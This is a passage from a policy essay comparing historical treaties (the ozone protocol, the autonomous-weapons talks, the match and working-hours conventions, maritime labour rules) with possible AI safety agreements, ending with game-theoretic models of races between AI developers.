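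The enormous publicity around the Antarctic ozone hole helped turn the vague Vienna convention into binding limits on CFCs, but the Vienna conference had already asked for a CFC protocol, if possible by 1987, before the discovery was published. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the delegates in Montreal had relied on global models and did not discuss Antarctica, because scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. Governments received firm proof that CFCs were responsible only around and after the signing. They agreed to cut production while there was still reasonable doubt about the cause, and tightened the limits into a full phase-out once that doubt had gone.

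Both sides of the dispute over AI rules can therefore cite the ozone case. Those who want early rules can point out that the Vienna Convention gave governments a forum and a timetable, which let them act within about two years of the discovery of the ozone hole. Those who would wait can reply that governments agreed no limits under it until evidence arrived, and that the delay did not prevent a solution. That reply depends on the danger developing slowly. Ozone loss built up over decades and could be measured long before it caused most of the expected cancers, but an AI accident might give no comparable warning.

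Industry support also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, backed international limits in 1986, when it had reason to think it could sell substitutes. The protocol's trade measures and entry threshold also made it unattractive to stay out. Every UN member eventually joined, and compliance has been good, with an important lapse in the 2010s, when factories in eastern China illegally produced one of the banned gases.

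### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

By contrast, states have so far agreed no treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Some of these weapons use no AI. Governments began discussing them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 framework convention to which the laser protocol belongs. Many hoped to repeat the success with lasers, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text.

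Pressure for a binding rule on autonomous weapons was strong by the autumn of 2026. UN Secretary-General Guterres had asked governments to conclude one by the end of the year, and in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The CCW's expert group had also reached consensus on elements that the rules might contain, but had not decided whether they would be binding.

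The parties met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The chair had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

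*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies report the same outcome. By Thursday evening delegates had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the text mentioned a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed able to define. During the night the treaty's supporters gave up the presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about two in the morning the draft still called on states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected those words too, and by half past three they had been removed.

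The final mandate gives the expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). This agreement is better than a collapse of the talks, and the parties had not committed to drafting an instrument in the previous 12 years. But every state that opposed binding rules in November 2026 will still have a veto in 2028.

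Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have a serious case. Some governments argue that existing humanitarian law is enough, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine picks the target. Armies also want autonomy because a drone that can finish its mission alone keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. And compliance with a ban would be hard to check, since a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. More than 100 states answer that the weapons create new problems, such as who is responsible when a machine makes an error that no person ordered.

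The split did not simply follow military strength. Antena 3 reports that China, Iran, and European and NATO states, including Ukraine, expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one. But it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. These statements are hard to reconcile unless some governments were willing to discuss a protocol they did not want. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegation had at least looked for a compromise, while Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks.

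A ban would have been preventive when the talks began, but Reuters now describes growing alarm over the use of these weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The Los Angeles Times reports that armies have not yet deployed them widely. Supporters of a ban could move the talks to another forum, as governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. That would probably produce a stronger treaty but lose the signatures of the states that build the most advanced weapons.

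### Do preventive bans succeed only when they are cheap?

Much of this record fits the explanation that states agree to preventive bans, and keep them, when the banned thing has little value to those who could build it. A fair test needs evidence of that value from before the outcome, because in hindsight the banned thing will seem to have had little value whenever a ban holds.

The space and seabed treaties pass that test. By 1967 the superpowers had missiles on land and in submarines that could reach each other's cities in about half an hour. A bomb in orbit would have cost more and passed over its target only at certain times, and a bomb on the seabed could not move away from an enemy that had found it. The ban on blinding lasers fits reasonably well too. Armies were developing these weapons, so they had some value, but soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy and could keep every other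 kind of military laser. The Antarctic Treaty is a looser fit. Several governments valued their territorial claims highly, but they could sign because the treaty let them keep those claims on paper.

The gas declaration shows that what states give up under a ban can change after they agree to it. In 1899, they gave up almost nothing by renouncing gas shells. By 1915 the German army was stuck in trench warfare and short of explosives, and Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry. The small sacrifice had helped to get the declaration adopted, but was not enough to preserve it once gas looked useful.

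American officials thought they could do without biological weapons, but Soviet officials evidently did not. The Soviet Union still signed the treaty banning them because, without inspections, it could take credit for the ban without giving up the weapons. How much a treaty requires the leading states to give up is therefore a better predictor of whether they comply than of whether they sign, at least where cheating is easy to hide.

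States may also refuse a treaty because of what they expect to gain later. Nobody could mine the Moon in 1979, so the Moon Agreement would have required its parties to give up nothing for decades, but the space powers still refused to join because of what the resources might one day be worth. Governments in 1899 presumably did not make that calculation for gas, because they could not foresee the war in which it would matter. Few governments today are likely to underestimate the future value of AI in the same way.

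Two agreements don't fit the explanation. The first is the phase-out of CFCs, which governments agreed to even though the chemicals were profitable and useful, although substitutes made the change cheaper. The second is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up the right to build the most powerful weapon in existence. It came after Hiroshima, so it was preventive only in limiting the spread of the bomb, and the five recognised nuclear powers kept their own. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted fewer nuclear rivals. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. Countries without the bomb also gained help with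 civilian nuclear power, as well as security from one another's restraint. Evidently, states can successfully ban something valuable if they get enough in return.

States' positions on autonomous weapons mostly match their prospects of leading the field. The United States, Russia and Israel all build advanced arms and all opposed binding rules, while most of the seven countries behind the main proposal have little prospect of leading. China's apparent openness to rules is an exception. It may reflect a real interest in limits, or Chinese diplomats may have known that Russia would block the text and that China would therefore not have to accept any.

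How much states and companies must give up under an AI safety rule depends heavily on what it prohibits. No developer profits from a model that copies itself onto other people's computers, so a ban on that outcome ought to be easy to agree on. Similarly, in November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither had wanted to hand to a machine. Required precautions would probably be harder to agree on, because a company that must test a model for months, or stop training it if the tests look bad, gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. A treaty limited to the easy prohibitions might be adopted quickly and still leave companies free to take the risks that lead to the forbidden outcome.

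### The treaties that people forget

The nine agreements are a small, non-random sample, because people who look for precedents start with treaties and miss the proposals that never became one. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed its nuclear weapons and all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The plan might have prevented the nuclear arms race. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It never entered into force, so it would not appear in a table like the one above, even though nuclear technology was far more valuable than anything on the seabed.

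Specialists make this mistake less often than campaigners. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. She argues that comparing the two technologies can be useful even when they differ greatly, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

The sample is also misleading about the treaties that held. If no state would have put a nuclear weapon on the seabed anyway, the Seabed Treaty prevented nothing, and its perfect record is little evidence that treaties work. It may still have reassured governments that would otherwise have prepared for seabed weapons. But no one can know what states would have done without these treaties, and a list of unbroken bans probably makes early agreement look more effective than it is. Dramatic failures have the opposite effect, because far more people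 have heard of the gas attacks at Ypres than of the protocol on blinding lasers.

One way to reduce the bias is to look at every proposal from a single conference, whether or not it was adopted. At The Hague in 1899, Russia asked governments to freeze the size of their armies and military budgets, and to forbid submarines and more powerful guns and explosives. They refused all of these, since each would have made some country give up a weapon that was already in service or close to it. They did agree to the declaration on gas, and to one that banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When the balloon ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships had begun to look useful, and France, Germany and Russia declined to sign.

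## What do labour standards show about rules that cost their first adopters?

Unlike the ban on bombing from balloons, labour rules cost their adopters money immediately. An employer may have to shorten the working week or buy a safer chemical when a foreign rival does not. Governments have tried to address this disadvantage by treaty for more than a century, and the record is much larger than for preventive arms control. By the summer of 1999, the International Labour Organization (ILO) had adopted 182 conventions, and its members had ratified them 6,604 times.

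The victors of the First World War set up the International Labour Organisation (ILO) in 1919. Governments, employers and trade unions all vote at its annual conference. The preamble to its *Constitution* describes the first-mover problem, stating that a nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour "is an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own.

People have argued since at least the 1780s that the economic effect of a labour rule depends on what other countries do. Jacques Necker, a French finance minister, wrote in 1788 that a country that abolished the weekly day of rest would gain an advantage only until others copied it. Bismarck told the German parliament in 1885 that Germany could fix a normal working day by itself only if it had a Chinese wall around it and needed no trade. He said an agreement would have to include the United States, England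 and every other industrial country, which he thought impossible. *Why do states commit to international labour standards?* (Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi, 2011) quotes both men and notes that opponents of factory laws routinely used the same reasoning. Reformers concluded from it that countries should act together.

### The ban on white phosphorus

White phosphorus matches would strike on any surface, but the fumes destroyed the jawbones of the people who made them, a necrosis that workers called phossy jaw. In September 1906, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed a convention at Bern that banned these matches from their territory, including imports. The British delegates abstained on instructions from London, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1906).

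Britain would sign the ban on white phosphorus matches only if every other country that exported them did too. The Earl of Lytton told the House of Lords in April 1907 that ministers had known this could not happen. The United States exported the matches, but its constitution prevented the federal government from making such a promise on behalf of the states. Hansard (1907) also records the government's reply that British factories had worked under strict special rules since 1900, with only five cases of necrosis in the first five years, two of them fatal. The Home Office had also worried about extra work for customs officers, higher match prices and the loss of parliamentary time for other reforms. Earl Beauchamp, speaking for the government, added that Sweden, Norway, Japan, Spain, Portugal, Belgium and Austria-Hungary had stayed out too.

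Hardly any of these reasons concerned foreign competition. The demand that everybody else sign first may therefore have been a polite way of refusing.

Britain changed its position in less than two years. Parliament passed a ban in 1908, and Britain joined the convention on 28 December (FCDO's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909)). Sweden, Japan and the United States had still not joined, so Britain had dropped its condition. The decisive fact was probably one Lytton had already mentioned, that Bryant and May, one of the country's leading manufacturers, made every kind of match without white phosphorus. The ban on imports also kept firms that switched to another process from losing home customers to foreign phosphorus matches, though they might still lose sales abroad. Some of the original signatories had even less to lose, since Denmark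 had banned white phosphorus in 1874 and the French state match monopoly had stopped using it in 1898.

Congress got around the American constitutional obstacle in 1912 by taxing white phosphorus matches so heavily that nobody could sell them at a profit. The tax protected American workers even though the United States never joined the convention.

The remaining countries took far longer. The convention entered into force on 1 January 1912, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank (*Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*). Ten countries had ratified it by the outbreak of the First World War. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported that thirteen more, including China, India and Japan, joined after the ILO recommended it to its members in 1919. Latecomers had five years to adjust after joining. Belgium sent delegates to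 Bern in 1906 but joined only in December 1922, so the ban did not bind it until the end of 1927, according to Verdragenbank.

The match ban succeeded, but in favourable conditions. Manufacturers had a substitute, the product was easy to test, and the first countries to adopt the ban could keep banned matches out of their own shops. Even so, a country bordering four of the original signatories was not bound by the ban until more than twenty years after the signing.

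### The eight-hour day waits for Britain

In November 1919 the ILO's first conference, in Washington, adopted the Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, which limits industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Employers had no cheap substitute for the hours they would lose. Britain had led the design of the ILO because its labour conditions were among the most advanced, and officials doubted that they could maintain them once free competition returned unless rival countries had similar ones. Britain therefore had more to gain than most from a common limit on hours, yet it never ratified the convention.

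Ratification by just Greece and Romania was enough to bring the convention into force on 13 June 1921, the date given in the UK Parliament's *Convention concerning Limiting hours of work in industrial undertakings*. By June 1924 Czechoslovakia, India and Bulgaria had also ratified it. Ratification was easier for India than it looks because the convention allowed it a 60-hour week.

Other governments said openly that they were waiting for their competitors. Thomas Shaw, the British minister of labour, summarised their positions in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1924). The Dutch legislature had approved ratification, but the Crown would complete it only when certain industrial rivals were sure to ratify. Belgium wanted the great powers that competed with it to go first. Finland noted that Sweden and other close competitors had not ratified. Some countries' reasons had little to do with rivals.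 Switzerland had just passed its own eight-hour laws and did not want to rewrite them, and Cuba wanted an exemption for raw sugar.

Many of these countries had already accepted most of the cost. An earlier answer in Hansard (1924) lists France, Belgium, Japan, Italy and Poland among the states that had limited working hours by law or decree without ratifying the convention. They had refused to promise to keep those limits. The unions wanted the convention to secure that promise, because they expected employers to press for longer hours as soon as one major country relaxed its rules.

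Britain also argued against ratifying the convention, although nearly 93 percent of its workers already had a week of 48 hours or less, according to an employers' pamphlet. The minister of labour, Arthur Steel-Maitland, quoted the pamphlet in the Commons (Hansard (1927)), but he objected that British courts would read the convention strictly and forbid the overtime that employers and unions had agreed on, while other countries would read it loosely. French railway rules, for instance, counted 12 hours of attendance as eight hours of work, and the chairman of a French parliamentary committee had admitted that some staff had 14-hour days. France's labour minister had also said he did not intend to make the law stricter after ratification. Britain wanted all the industrial powers to "ratify the same thing, knowing what that thing is", in Lord Balfour's words.

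This argument was stronger than the one about matches. A government that expects to keep its word loses if its rivals sign the same text and do less. Ministers from the main powers had met in London in 1926 to agree on a common interpretation, but the British railway companies' lawyers then advised that this interpretation was wrong.

Domestic politics played a part too. British employers and a powerful railway union opposed the convention. The head of the international trade union federation complained that two million British workers were keeping many millions of others from the benefit. Some of the claims made about other countries were false. In 1925 Joynson-Hicks, the home secretary, gave as one reason for resisting ILO conventions that Britain was the only country that ever adopted them. A month later a fellow Conservative read the House the actual totals: Britain had ratified seven,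 Czechoslovakia seven, India eight and Italy ten.

Several states tried to break the deadlock by ratifying on condition that their rivals did too. In 1925 Steel-Maitland could name only Italy as having done so (Hansard's *Hours of Labour Washington Convention*), but by 1930 there were five conditional ratifications and nine full ones (Hansard's *Washington Hours Convention*). In March 1938 the minister of labour reported 18 full ratifications and four conditional ones, whose terms are given below (Hansard, 1938).

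| Country | Its ratification would take effect when these countries had ratified |
|---|---|
| Austria | The main industrial states of Europe that belonged to the ILO, and the neighbours with which Austria had economic relations |
| France | Germany and Britain |
| Italy | Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland |
| Latvia | Any three of the states "of chief industrial importance" |

Britain and Germany never ratified, so the French and Italian ratifications never took effect. A country that ratifies conditionally risks little if the others stay out, and it gives them a reason to join. But this works only if the country the others are waiting for makes a matching offer. In the 1925 debate, the Liberal Herbert Fisher suggested that Britain ratify on condition that Germany and one or two other powers did too. That might have brought the French ratification into effect, if each government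 had accepted a conditional ratification as meeting its own condition. The convention had no rule on whether a conditional ratification counted.

Competition clearly delayed ratification, but a government that wanted the rule badly enough could go ahead before its rivals. In 1924 Belgium would not ratify before its competitors, but by 1930 it had ratified in full, without Britain, France or Germany. During the 1930s Spain also dropped the condition it had attached to its ratification.

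### Supervision with very little force

The founders of the ILO had considered stronger rules on ratification. Italy's delegates proposed that conventions bind members automatically, with a right of appeal to the League of Nations. Britain's delegates proposed that each member count as having ratified a convention after a year unless its legislature had rejected it. Other delegates thought both ideas too intrusive. The compromise, Article 19 of the ILO constitution, requires each government to put a new convention before its national legislature or other competent authority within a year, or 18 months in exceptional cases. The legislature may still refuse to ratify it.

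That duty stops a government from killing a convention by never bringing it up, and gives supporters an occasion to demand a debate.

States that ratify a convention must report on what they have done, now every three years for the most important conventions and every six for most others. A committee of independent jurists examines the reports, and unions and employers can send in their own accounts. The ILO can also ask for reports on conventions that a state has not ratified. Under a 1998 declaration, all members commit to respect the principles behind the core conventions, on union rights, forced labour, child labour and discrimination, whether or not they have ratified them. The ILO also gives technical help, which matters to poor countries that want to comply but have few inspectors.

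If a state persistently breaks a convention it has ratified, a conference delegate or another member that has ratified the convention can complain, and the ILO may appoint a commission of inquiry. If the state ignores the commission's recommendations, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution allows the Governing Body to recommend whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient". Until it was amended in 1946, the constitution provided for economic measures against such states.

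The ILO first used Article 33 in 2000, against Myanmar's military government over forced labour. Chau and Kanbur (2001), in *The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions*, treat the rarity of the case as a sign that there is little explicit enforcement. The ILO asked its members to review their dealings with Myanmar, but had no power to block trade itself. In 2003 the US Congress banned imports from Myanmar, citing the ILO's condemnation. The government later let the ILO handle complaints about forced labour, and the ILO lifted its measures in 2012 and 2013 as the country opened up. Conditions worsened again after the 2021 coup, and the ILO's conference invoked Article 33 against Myanmar a second time in June 2025.

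The ILO took longer to act against Belarus. A commission of inquiry reported in 2004 that the government was suppressing independent unions. The European Union withdrew trade preferences over this in 2007, but the ILO's conference did not invoke Article 33 until June 2023. In more than a century, the ILO has used this measure, its strongest, three times, each time against a government that was already isolated. Its findings had some force when a large market used them as grounds for its own sanctions, but that puts little pressure on the largest markets themselves.

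### Inspecting other countries' ships

Shipping should be the worst case for a first mover, because an owner can register a vessel in almost any country. A state that demands better conditions for crews may lose its fleet to another flag. The Maritime Labour Convention, which the ILO adopted in February 2006, sets minimum standards for seafarers' contracts, pay, hours of rest, living quarters and medical care. Its drafters addressed competition between flags by giving ports much of the enforcement.

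A ship of 500 gross tons or more on international voyages must carry a certificate from its flag state showing that it meets the standards. Any party to the convention may inspect a foreign ship in its port, and may detain it if conditions on board are dangerous or the breach is serious or repeated. The parties must not treat ships from states that have not ratified more favourably than ships from those that have. An owner therefore saves little by moving to a flag outside the convention, because the ship will still call at ports that enforce the rules, and without a certificate it can expect a closer inspection. The United States has not ratified, but its Coast Guard issues statements of voluntary compliance to help American ships avoid trouble in foreign ports.

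The convention needed ratification by at least 30 states with at least a third of the world's shipping tonnage. The tonnage requirement was met first. Liberia ratified in June 2006, and the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas, Panama and Norway had followed by early 2009. These five registered more than 40 percent of world tonnage, and four of them were open registries that critics had long accused of selling low standards. The thirtieth state did not ratify until August 2012, and the convention took effect a year later. More than 100 states, which register over 90 percent of the world's tonnage, have now ratified it.

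The early ratifications by open registries suggest that the design changed their incentives. Their customers would face inspections anyway, so a recognised certificate was worth selling. Shipowners' organisations had also helped negotiate the text, because reputable owners disliked losing business to operators who underpaid their crews.

In the first year after the convention took effect, inspectors in the network that covers Europe and Canada detained 113 ships over labour conditions. Detention penalises one ship within days, whereas Article 33 penalises a government after years of correspondence. A port official needs much less courage to detain a ship than a diplomat needs to accuse a great power. But inspectors are better at checking cabins and contracts than working hours. Researchers at the World Maritime University reported in 2020 that crews commonly adjust their records of work and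 rest to satisfy the rules.

This system would be hard to copy for most goods. Inspectors can check working conditions on a ship when it is in port, but they cannot tell from an imported shirt how long the person who sewed it worked. Governments could instead have used trade law to tie market access to labour standards, but in 1996 the members of the World Trade Organization left those standards to the International Labour Organization.

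### Do states follow their competitors?

In the cases above, governments announced their reasons, but governments are not always candid. Statistical studies avoid that problem by looking at when states ratified.

The economists Chau and Kanbur studied how 97 countries ratified four core conventions from 1950 to 1992, on collective bargaining, forced labour, discrimination and the minimum age for work. They estimated the chance that a country that had not yet ratified a convention would do so in a given year. Half of the developing countries ratified the forced labour convention within about three years of its adoption or of their own independence. The conventions on bargaining and discrimination took about ten years to reach that share, and the one on minimum age had not reached it after twenty.

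Chau and Kanbur found that income, openness to trade, education and political rights generally did not explain which countries ratified labour conventions. Countries with Scandinavian legal systems were more likely to ratify, and those with socialist systems less likely. For the conventions on bargaining and forced labour, a country was also more likely to ratify if more of its peers had done so. This held whether peers were defined by type of exports, level of development or region, but a further test showed the effect only among developing countries. States may have been following their competitors, but the result fits imitation of neighbours equally well, since it did not depend on whether the peers were rivals in trade.

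Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi tried to separate the effects of economic competition and social pressure on ratification. They studied 187 countries and seven core conventions, measuring competition by how similar two countries' exports were and social pressure by how many international organisations both countries belonged to. In their draft, which used data from 1960 to 1999, ratification by competitors affected whether a country ratified only one convention, on the abolition of forced labour, while ratification by states with many shared memberships had an effect for five. Embarrassment may therefore have been a stronger motive than competition. Thomas Shaw had appealed to embarrassment in 1925, when he told the Commons that he blushed for Britain at meetings with foreign employers and unions.

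The published article, *Why do states commit to international labor standards?* (2014), extended the period to 1948–2009 and reported strong evidence for both motives. Its appendix used another measure of export similarity and found a significant effect of competitors' ratification for six of the seven conventions, all but minimum age. The draft had used the same kind of measure and found an effect for one. The longer period, finer trade categories or different controls may explain the change, but a change from one convention to six shows that the result depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. It is reasonable to believe that competitors influence ratification, but unwise to rely on any estimate of the size of that influence.

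The appendix also identifies countries that ratified when hardly any of their competitors or associates had. Britain, Norway and Sweden ratified the convention on freedom to join a union this way in 1949, and five more countries followed in 1950, including Austria and Mexico. Most of the countries on the list were democracies with above-average incomes. Britain had refused to lead on working hours, but unions had been legal there for generations when it ratified this convention. Some country always has to ratify first, so there will always be such a list, but this one suggests that the first to ratify tend to be countries where the rule changes little.

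The appendix also tests the role of domestic politics. In democracies, ratification of the equal pay convention by a country's associates mattered only where women held a middling share of legislative seats, between about 3 and 13 percent. The proposed explanation is that foreign examples help when domestic supporters are strong enough to use them but too weak to win alone. The evidence is only suggestive, since the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level.

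### Does ratification improve conditions?

Chau and Kanbur argued that ratifying countries have higher standards than they would otherwise, but they derived this from a model rather than from measurements of working conditions. In the model, a country's gain from ratifying is

B − k(ŝ − s)²

where s is the standard the country would choose by itself, ŝ is the higher standard in the convention, and B is a fixed benefit of ratifying, such as technical help. The factor k is positive if falling short of the standard costs more after ratification than before. A country that already meets the standard simply gains B. If breaking a ratified convention cost nothing extra, k would be zero, and B alone would determine who ratified. The economists assume that B has no systematic connection with labour standards. They found clear patterns in who ratified, so they concluded that k was above zero and that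 ratification raised standards.

The assumption about B is the weak point. Scandinavian governments may value the prestige of signing treaties more than others do, and their countries also have good labour conditions. In that case the patterns would appear even if ratification had no effect.

Later work measured conditions more directly and reached a gloomier result. *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights*, which covers 1981 to 2011, reports in its abstract that ratification of the core conventions goes with less respect for workers' rights. It raises the possibility that ratification undercuts the rights it recognises, perhaps because a government can point to the treaty instead of acting. But governments with poor records may also ratify to deflect criticism, and researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, so the finding does not establish that ratification weakened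 those rights. It is still a good reason not to count ratifications as improvements.

The fear of being undercut may be exaggerated. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has global trade competition really led to a race to the bottom*, found no evidence that competition for exports had driven labour standards down in most of the world's countries over nearly three decades. Earlier research on whether ratification harms trade was mixed. According to Chau and Kanbur, the OECD found no relationship between ratification and exports in 1996, while a study the next year found that ratification of some core conventions was associated with weaker exports. If the cost was small on average, many governments waited for rivals to ratify when those rivals posed little threat. But a government cannot know in advance whether its own losses will be average, and an employer who expects to lose orders will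 lobby against ratification even if long-run losses are usually small.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Labour reformers had evidence that AI campaigners lack, because the harm was visible and continuous. Doctors could examine a match worker's jaw, and officials could count the cases that occurred under a new rule, as Earl Beauchamp did for the House of Lords. An injured worker could also join a union that would campaign for the treaty. A rule proposed before any incident has no injured people to campaign for it. The ILO itself adopted a convention on major industrial accidents only in 1993, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands.

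Factories are also comparatively easy to inspect. They have addresses and shift times, and their employees can tell an inspector whether the posted hours are accurate. An AI developer can train a model in a distant data centre, and an outsider who sees only the finished product may learn little about how the developer tested it or what it did in earlier tests. In this respect a model is more like a shirt than a ship, whose working conditions can be inspected in port. AI companies do have employees who can report violations, but far fewer people can understand those reports. Even a rule as simple as an eight-hour limit can mean different things in different countries, as the dispute over French railways shows, and a duty to keep "unacceptable risk" below a threshold leaves much more room for interpretation.

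The greatest difference between labour standards and AI norms is probably how long a first mover's disadvantage could last. No single advance decided the competition in cotton or matches. A country that shortened its working week and lost orders could invest in better machines, renegotiate wages or, at worst, repeal the law. Belgium risked losing orders when it ratified the hours convention before its larger neighbours, but it did not risk falling behind for good. Some AI developers and officials believe that a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up, especially if AI systems speed up their own development. If they are right, even a small delay could hurt a first mover in AI far more than it hurt the match manufacturers.

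Agreement on AI would be easier in one respect, because a few countries contain nearly all the leading AI developers and fewer governments would have to move together. The hours convention stalled among a dozen or so industrial states, each of which watched several others. But if one of the main AI countries refused, the others could not do what Britain did with matches, which was to join anyway on the ground that the missing countries mattered little.

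## Why does fear of losing to a rival deter the first mover?

A government can believe that a danger is serious, want every country to guard against it, and still refuse to go first. France, for example, ratified the Hours of Work Convention on condition that Germany and Britain did too. Some AI companies have likewise reserved the right to relax a safety rule if competitors do not follow a similar one. A small game with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to refuse to go first.

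### Two rivals and a shared disaster

In this example with illustrative numbers, two rivals (states or companies) each choose either to restrain themselves or to race. Leaving aside the damage from a disaster, each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If one or both race, both also lose L, the expected damage from a disaster (its probability multiplied by the harm it would do), because a disaster would hurt the careful side too.

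| One side's payoff | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | 0 − L |
| It races | 4 − L | 1 − L |

If the rival races, racing is better than restraint by 1, however large L is, because the danger exists either way and a side that holds back also loses the competition. If the rival restrains, racing is better only when 4 − L is more than 3, that is, when L is below 1.

So when L is below 1, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both sides race and get 1 − L, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, since each side would gain by breaking it.

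When L is above 1, the situation becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and otherwise prefers to race. Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. The expected payoffs are

restraint: 3p − (1 − p)L

racing: p(4 − L) + (1 − p)(1 − L)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves pL − 1, so restraint is the better choice only if p is greater than 1/L. If L is 2, a side must think there is more than a 50 percent chance that its rival will show restraint. If L is 5, the chance must be more than 20 percent.

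Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each side. A government that puts its probability at 0.5 percent has an L of 0.5 and will race however much it trusts its rival. At 2 percent, it will hold back only if p is above 0.5, and at 5 percent only if p is above 0.2. An incident that raises officials' estimates from 2 to 5 percent therefore makes restraint possible between governments that trust each other much less, even if the technology is no more dangerous than before. Before any incident, L looks small, so early rules require more trust than later ones would, and governments also see less reason to give it.

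The two governments may also disagree about L, and one sceptical government is enough to prevent restraint by both. If one thinks L is 5 and the other thinks it is 0.5, the second will race. If the first knows this, it will race too, because it would get −5 by holding back and −4 by racing.

Some heads of AI companies describe preferences that fit an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men. Such statements are weak evidence, since a chief executive risks little by favouring a pause he does not expect.

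Supporters of racing, by contrast, tend to see a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out their view in a payoff table much like the one above, then disputes it, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race. The example treats p as fixed, but if racing lowers p, a country that races for the payoff of 4 will probably end up with 1 − L.

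### Changing the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, studied this kind of game for AI companies, using variables instead of numbers. They found that a company has more reason to cooperate if it trusts the others more, gains more from mutual cooperation, loses less when others don't reciprocate, gains less by exploiting others, or loses more when everybody defects. Each factor corresponds to a number in the example. With L at 2, raising the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to 0.5 lowers the necessary p from 0.5 to 0.33. Cutting the lone racer's gain from 4 to 3.5 instead lowers it to 0.4. A government that cannot make its rival more trustworthy can still try to reduce what the victim loses from a betrayal or what the betrayer gains.

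The analysis assumes that being first is valuable, and Askell and colleagues concede that this may be false for AI. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear. Some business research suggests that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If a lone racer got only 2.5 in the example, restraint could be the better choice even with no risk of disaster, as long as p was above two-thirds.

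Drug companies also value speed, but they generally do not compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive. When Askell and colleagues wrote, these pressures were weaker for AI companies. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018. A company has good reason to ask for a rule that binds its competitors if it would otherwise have to pay for the same safeguards alone.

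Trust can also make a side more likely to race. Suppose one racer causes expected damage of 0.5 but two racers together cause 3. If the rival shows restraint, racing gives 3.5 and restraint gives 3. If the rival races, racing gives −2 and restraint gives −0.5. Each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so the more confident a side is of its rival's restraint, the more reason it has to race. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in their notes. It would matter for AI if people thought they could tolerate one reckless developer but not two.

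### What the models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. When e equals 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

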